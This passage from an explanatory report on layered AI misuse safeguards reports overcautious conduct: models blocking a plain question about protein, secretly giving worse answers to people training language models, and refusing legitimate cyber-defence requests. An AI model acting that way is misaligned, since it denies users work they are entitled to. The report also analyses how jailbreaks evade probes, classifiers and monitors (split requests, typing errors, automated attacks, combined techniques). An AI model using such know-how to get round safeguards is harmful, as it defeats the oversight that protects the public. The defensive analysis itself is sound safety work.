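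Their chosen probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens, weighting some tokens more heavily, and uses the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Using the highest score risks false alarms, because each extra window is another chance for one. One probe that used the highest scores of individual tokens caught all the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

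These attacks placed a harmful request before, within or after the code. A request split into pieces that look innocent separately is harder to catch, because no ten-token window would contain enough to trigger detection. Many-shot prompts are probably easier, because they repeat harmful material throughout. Kramár and colleagues cite them as a reason for designing probes that handle long prompts, but their main results don't include a separate many-shot test.

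Altered text can affect probes as well as guard models. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a few ordinary typing errors, about three characters per prompt, weakened a probe that read the activations at a single position. Averaging over many positions may reduce this problem, since one disturbed token then matters less, but finding out would require testing Anthropic's probe on altered prompts.

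Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer. But attacks can still get past some probes, the classifiers that read these activations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. The probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the 100 prompts from an automated attack designed with knowledge of the probe. A similar probe on Llama 2 blocked 49% of the attack prompts.

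Their probe read one layer and judged only the prompt, while Anthropic's reads every layer, monitors the answer too, and was trained on many jailbreaks. Anthropic's claim may therefore hold for its own probe, but operators shouldn't assume it holds for a simpler one. A probe also needs new testing before it is used in another product or for another kind of harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open problem and says that detecting help with biological weapons would need its own training data and policies.

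### The complete system

Anthropic's final system puts these parts together. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model generates its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined logit is 1.2, or about a 77% probability of harm. If the classifier gives −4 instead, the combined logit is −0.15, or about 46%. The classifier can therefore bring an exchange that the probe scored as harmful below 50%, but only if its own logit is fairly strongly negative.

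The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute itself, so $0.33 + 0.10$ in the cost formula becomes about 0.055. This eightfold saving agrees with the one Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The table compares the four systems. The intervals are calculated from the published counts, and compute is scaled so that the separate classifiers use 100.

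| System | High-risk vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Relative compute | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
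| Final system with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to explain. The final system refused less traffic than the separate classifiers but more than the cascade without a probe, so its clearest advantage over that cascade is that it uses less compute. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking it, while the older systems' rates come from their first week after deployment. Ordinary traffic may have changed in between.

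### Is the final system harder to break?

The measured rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by a factor of 3.7, from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand queries, but the first rate is based on 13 discoveries and the second on only one. The intervals in the table show which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with each count, assuming that discoveries are independent and happen at a constant rate (a Poisson model). The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap, so the true improvement could be much larger than a factor of 3.7 or nonexistent.

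Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, so a direct comparison is more informative. The final system received 22.2% of the combined queries to these two systems. If both were equally easy to break, each of the 14 discoveries would have a 22.2% chance of falling on the final system. The probability that it would have at most one is

$$0.778^{14} + 14(0.222)(0.778)^{13} \approx 0.15.$$

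A result this favourable would happen about 15% of the time even if the final system were no safer, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's measured rate.

The evidence for reading the prompt and answer together is somewhat stronger. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that do this. If these systems were no safer than the separate classifiers, a result this good would occur only about 4.5% of the time. But combining the three after seeing their results makes the calculation less strict than a planned test. Queries from one tester are also not independent, because someone who finds a promising approach may send thousands of variations of it.

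The tests also used different models. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the improvement could come from the models' own safety training, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers the old questions with their grading lists. The higher reward and extra information should have helped them, but the new questions may have been harder.

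A bounty programme can also miss attacks that outsiders find. No attack in the programme worked on all eight questions, but experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty results therefore need support from independent tests and from reviews of suspicious accounts.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. Testers found one vulnerability, which worked on at least six of the eight questions and so meets this definition. The claim is true only if a universal jailbreak has to get detailed answers to all eight.

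### Why layers can fail together

Adding a layer helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed express this with a standard formula. If two layers judge the same inputs, miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attacks, and have misses with correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the correlation $\rho$ between them is 0 and only 1% of attacks get past both. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If $\rho$ is 1, both layers miss the same attacks, so 10% get through, as many as with one layer.

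OpenAI's figures for monitoring GPT-5.6 give an idea of realistic values. If OpenAI's overall rates count the cases that both the prompt check and the answer check missed, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.39 for biology and 0.74 for cybersecurity. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research from before language models, in which Knight and Leveson found that several versions of the same program did not fail independently.

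Anthropic's final system averages two scores instead of letting either layer block an exchange on its own. Here too, the second score helps more when its errors are less correlated with the first's. If the two errors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, averaging the scores multiplies that variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. Averaging therefore removes 5% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9 and 25% when it is 0.5.

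Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The rankings from their probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those from two separate classifiers of different sizes. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute than either of them.

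This supports the researchers' explanation that the probe picks up signals the separate classifiers miss. But two classifiers can rank most attempts differently and still miss the same few. The combination's lower attack success rate is better evidence, though the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data. That probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well.

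Google's results also suggest that probes and language models make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. When another model hid the harmful requests inside stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Combining two classifiers can help most when each is better on a different kind of attack, as these were, although both were weak against the stories.

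Adding a different kind of defence does not always add protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences together, including a perplexity filter, two probes, a version of SmoothLLM's voting and a guard model. The guard blocked 786 of 800 attack prompts for Vicuna-7B. Four of the other six defences used different methods, but they left the model's reply unchanged almost every time and so gave almost no protection against this attack. The guard's effectiveness also depended on the attack. With the guard in place, one automated attack succeeded on 3% of attempts and another on 19%.

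Defence layers also tend to fail together because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever defence is in place. Adding layers can't remove this cause. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on Vicuna without any defence, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of defences clearly exceeded that level. Correlated failures may therefore come from weaknesses in the answering model rather than a flaw that two classifiers share.

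Measuring each layer separately can also make the whole system look safer than it is. Without the guard, the attack succeeded on 65% of requests against the strongest single defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a success rate of 47% against all six defences together by counting the requests on which every defence had failed when attacked alone. When they attacked the combined system, the rate was 57%. McKenzie and colleagues, whom they cite, have also shown that attackers can defeat layered safeguards one stage at a time.

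False alarms were even harder to predict. When the seven defences were tested separately, at least one of them caused a refusal on 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. On a second set, chosen to test over-refusal, it refused 398 of 400. The defences interacted because some of them changed the prompt or the instructions the model received. These were small, old models with a cautious system prompt that caused many refusals by itself, so the rates are weak evidence about Anthropic's system, which refuses far less. But they show why an operator has to test the assembled system on harmless prompts as well as attacks.

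## Testing and monitoring a deployed system

An operator should test the assembled system before release and keep testing it afterwards, because attackers change their methods and companies change their models and guards.

### Four versions of each request

A safety evaluation checks whether a model responded appropriately to a given input, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The appropriate response to a harmless request is to answer it, so a test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, it pairs a request to plan a modern version of a famous robbery with a request for an account of the original.

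Results from models that companies have since replaced show why measuring one error rate isn't enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.1 out of 100 on the harmful prompts, but an over-refusal score of 21.8 on the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 for risk and 1.4 for over-refusal.

To measure the effect of altered text, a tester can alter a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart in the same way, then compare how often the guard flags each one before and after. If the guard flags both more often, it is probably reacting to the strange text, as the Granite Guardian models did. If it flags the harmful prompt less often and the harmless one as rarely as before, it probably can't read the altered request.

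Few-shot prompts need to be tested in more versions. The tester can put harmful demonstrations, harmless demonstrations or none before the same final request, and then alter the demonstrations, the request or both. The number of demonstrations should range up to the most that fit in a prompt, because a defence that holds against 32 may fail against 256. Some harmless prompts should contain harmful examples for a good reason, such as teaching a model to classify abusive messages.

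The tester should set the decision threshold using ordinary traffic and keep it fixed during the test. The tester should also hide at least one whole class of alteration, such as splitting, from the guard's developers until the end. Even a hidden test becomes less informative with reuse, because developers who adjust the guard after each result are gradually training it on the test.

Attackers can retry, so the results should include the share of requests that get through at least once in a stated number of attempts. The tester has to measure this share directly rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate, because failures on the same request tend to occur together. The tester can measure what each layer contributes by recording every layer's decision with blocking off, then repeating the test with blocking on.

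The test also has to cover every route into the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking and logging for contractors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the problem. An operator could catch such mistakes by regularly sending known harmful prompts through each route and checking that the system blocks and logs them.

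### Checking the judge

Large tests produce too many answers for people to grade, so a model usually grades them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on leading models for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and their *AI Security Leaderboard* gives an unusually full account of how well the automated grading worked. Three automated graders scored each answer for how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it passed all three.

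Members of FAR.AI's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) then labelled 600 answers by hand. They did a second, blind review of every answer where their label differed from the judge's. The judge matched the final labels on 89.0% of answers. It counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

These errors change what a measured success rate means. If an attack really succeeds on a share $s$ of requests, the judge will on average report

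$$m = s\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-s)\,\text{FPR},$$

where FNR and FPR are the judge's own false negative and false positive rates. Solving for the real rate gives

$$s = \frac{m-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. Given their judge's error rates, a measured success rate of 75% corresponds to a real rate of about 98%. In cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11.4% of successes, the real rate would be about 84%. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and not count as universal.

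This correction assumes that the judge's errors are spread evenly, which is unlikely. The judge is probably more likely to miss an answer with little detail than a detailed one, and the best jailbreaks tend to produce detailed answers. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, so reaching the standard was possible. But the judge misses many more successes than it wrongly reports, so the test probably makes models look safer than they are, especially in biology.

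### The cost of finding a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's main measure is the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 common techniques, which they could combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500.

Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many queries, so the researchers tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. Even with only eight requests, the first stage removes most weak combinations and keeps most strong ones. A combination that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing it, compared with about 6% for one that works 20% of the time.

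The table shows the results from July 2026. It counts every combination that was universal in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
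| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost they could measure. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations were universal, there would be 300,000 working attacks, but a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 failures make that many working attacks less likely but don't rule them out.

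The announcement also exaggerates by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical report requires success in only one domain, and none of the expert's combinations was a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

The gap between the models is far too large for the judge's errors to explain. Still, the dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and the graders didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The test also used only fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to the model's replies can do better. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it had tried. The time needed rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

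Davies also found that, within a single model, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting help with other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Companies put most effort into the domains they consider most dangerous, so a good test result on weapons is weak evidence of safety against fraud or harassment.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For models released in November 2026, the chances were 1.4% (chemical) and 2.9% (biological) for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test prompts private so they don't end up in training data.

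The same average success rate per attempt can result from very different situations. A rate of 1.4% could mean that one attack in 70 works every time, which would be a universal jailbreak, or that every attack works once in 70 tries. A universal jailbreak would be much more useful to someone who needs dozens of answers. FAR.AI's measure is designed to find universal jailbreaks, but it would not count an attack that works on half of all requests.

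The rate also depends on who is attacking. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of them had any success, averaging 133 breaks each. The rate across models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants could each send over a thousand messages, but the operator of a real service might have suspended their accounts long before that.

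### Refusals and harmless answers in one score

Unlike those two measures, an index launched by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026 penalises a model for refusing everything. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. It draws on five tests, including a version of FORTRESS and a new test of common jailbreak techniques.

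A combined score makes models easy to rank but doesn't show which kind of error each one makes more often. For example, if refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 88.7. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones gets the same score. Operators such as a hospital or a children's homework service would want to know which model they were buying, so they should look at the two rates separately.

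Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where classifiers may block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without classifiers. This is realistic, because an attacker who downloads a model can run it without a classifier. But a proprietary model's lead could then come from its classifiers rather than its safety training, and an open-weight model might score much higher with a good classifier.

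The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These harms are important but also the easiest to judge. The index deliberately leaves out areas where the right answer depends on context and over-refusal is likely to be harder to avoid.

None of the three headline measures gives a separate result for misspelled text or few-shot prompts. FAR.AI's 67 techniques include encodings, look-alike characters and invented examples of earlier compliance, but the public report omits which techniques worked. Gray Swan's rates combine single messages with longer conversations, and Artificial Analysis combines five tests into one number. An operator worried about altered few-shot prompts will have to test the system with them directly.

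### A model that reviews its own conversations

Testing before release can't cover everything users will try, so operators also review conversations after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude reviews its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, whether the model refused, and the reasons for these judgments.

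The review needs little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its calculations are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. The review adds less than 2% to the computation, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier, a model instructed to look for misuse. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%.

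These are rates of agreement with another model, so they don't show how much misuse the method catches. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them. Self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80 and anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its real detection rate could be between 62% and 82%. Reading a random sample of conversations that neither system flagged could narrow this range, although finding rare misuse this way takes a large sample.

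Altered text could make the problem worse. If neither model can interpret a certain encoding, both will pass the conversation, and the comparison will show no error. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, a blog post by the developer O'Shei (2026), makes the related objection that a prompt which persuades the model to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A separate guard at least takes no part in the conversation. However, Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

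More capable models seem to be better at catching violations. Phoenix describes a comparison of four model sizes in which the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again with a false positive rate of 1%. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and detection of those harms hardly fell. This is good evidence that the method can recognise kinds of harm it wasn't trained on, but weaker evidence that it can recognise familiar harms when the spelling is altered.

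### From flags to accounts

A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for blocking, because if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Anthropic uses the method to flag conversations for later review, and Phoenix reports that the system groups the flags by organisation every night.

Weak flags can be fairly reliable when grouped by account, because innocent accounts should collect few of them. Suppose reviewers look at any account with at least five flags in 100 conversations. An innocent account gets one false flag on average and has about a 0.3% chance of being reviewed. An account with 10 harmful conversations has about a 99% chance of being reviewed if the method catches 78% of them.

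This calculation holds only if errors are independent, and they often aren't. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses has conversations every day that look like attacks, so it could get dozens of false flags. An attacker who has found an alteration that the reviewing model can't read might get no flags at all. Reviewers should therefore read the flagged conversations, and sometimes ask the customer about them, before closing an account over a cluster of flags.

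Delayed review also gives attackers less information. Phoenix reports that when Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block, it only lowered attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from a block which wording failed and can then change the prompt and try again. They learn nothing from a silent flag, but the harmful answer still reaches them.

### When someone finds a failure

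The quickest response to a new jailbreak is to block it, as OpenAI did with the cybersecurity jailbreak it found for GPT-5.6 Sol. But close variations of a blocked prompt can still work, so Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovery into a general pattern and adding it to future tests. Developers don't always do this. According to FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a publicly known jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers also need to test each patch on harmless prompts, since the easiest way to stop an attack may be to block everything that resembles it.

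If the jailbreak came from a user, the operator has to decide what to do about the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or remove them. Anthropic can also disable a single tool for an account that shows signs of misuse. These smaller steps matter because the evidence is often uncertain. A warning may be appropriate for a researcher who typed one alarming question, but it is too lenient for a customer with thousands of clear violations. In one case that Phoenix describes, self-assessment found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

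Removing an account may only send the attacker elsewhere. FAR.AI's results suggest that someone whom Claude Fable 5 refused in July could have got help from Grok 4.5 for less than $100. Companies can therefore protect people better if they share what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It shared information about some of them with authorities and other companies. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos models. These models' stricter safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable was public for only part of that period, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

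Outside researchers also need a safe way to report jailbreaks. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5. When it launched the programme, Anthropic pointed out that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, news reports can use "jailbreak" both for a prompt that produces a single rude reply and for one that gets help with weapons.

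In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use. A shared rating could help companies decide which reports need a response within hours, and it would make bounty results easier to compare.

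Sharing a detailed report of a weakness can be difficult because it helps defenders repair the weakness but may also help attackers use it. FAR.AI therefore gave the companies an unredacted version before publication and left the details out of the public one. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a survey of experts, sharing information about incidents and developing ways to audit AI companies scored about the same for importance (37.9 and 36.8), but auditing scored 1.74 for cost-effectiveness and incident sharing only 0.08. Recruitment was partly through professional networks, so other experts might have ranked the two differently.

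### What legitimate users lose

Strict safeguards can block ordinary questions. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system handed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This happened because Anthropic had broadly blocked biology at launch. Anthropic argued that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that the block let it release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier. The block protected the public from a risk Anthropic couldn't yet measure well, but it made the model less useful to biologists and students.

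Users objected more strongly to a safeguard they couldn't see. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models, without telling them. After a backlash, Anthropic switched to openly passing these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity, where users got a notice.

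A notice that helps an honest user rephrase a question also helps an attacker, but telling users still seems the better policy for visible blocks. People who can't tell that an answer is deliberately worse may rely on it, and an attacker can often detect the drop in quality anyway. Operators can keep the details of later review private without misleading anyone about the answer they received.

Later review also reduces users' privacy, however. In a headline, Phoenix accuses Claude of secretly monitoring its users around the clock, and users can't see the assessments. Some businesses pay for a service that keeps none of their conversations, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over many requests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic began a public test of a system for these customers in November 2026. The system looks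 for such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This limits what Anthropic holds, but employees may still object to their employer keeping the records.

Refusals are a particular problem for security workers, because defending a network involves many of the same tasks as attacking one. In the cyber-defence competition described earlier, models refused some of the defenders' requests. Giving vetted organisations a less restricted model helps those that qualify, but a freelance tester or a small hospital's only technician may not qualify.

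Anthropic has since reduced these interruptions. According to Kelly, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company reported that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Fewer interventions help programmers, but the number can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because it has become more lenient. Running the old and new safeguards on the same matched prompts would show which happened.
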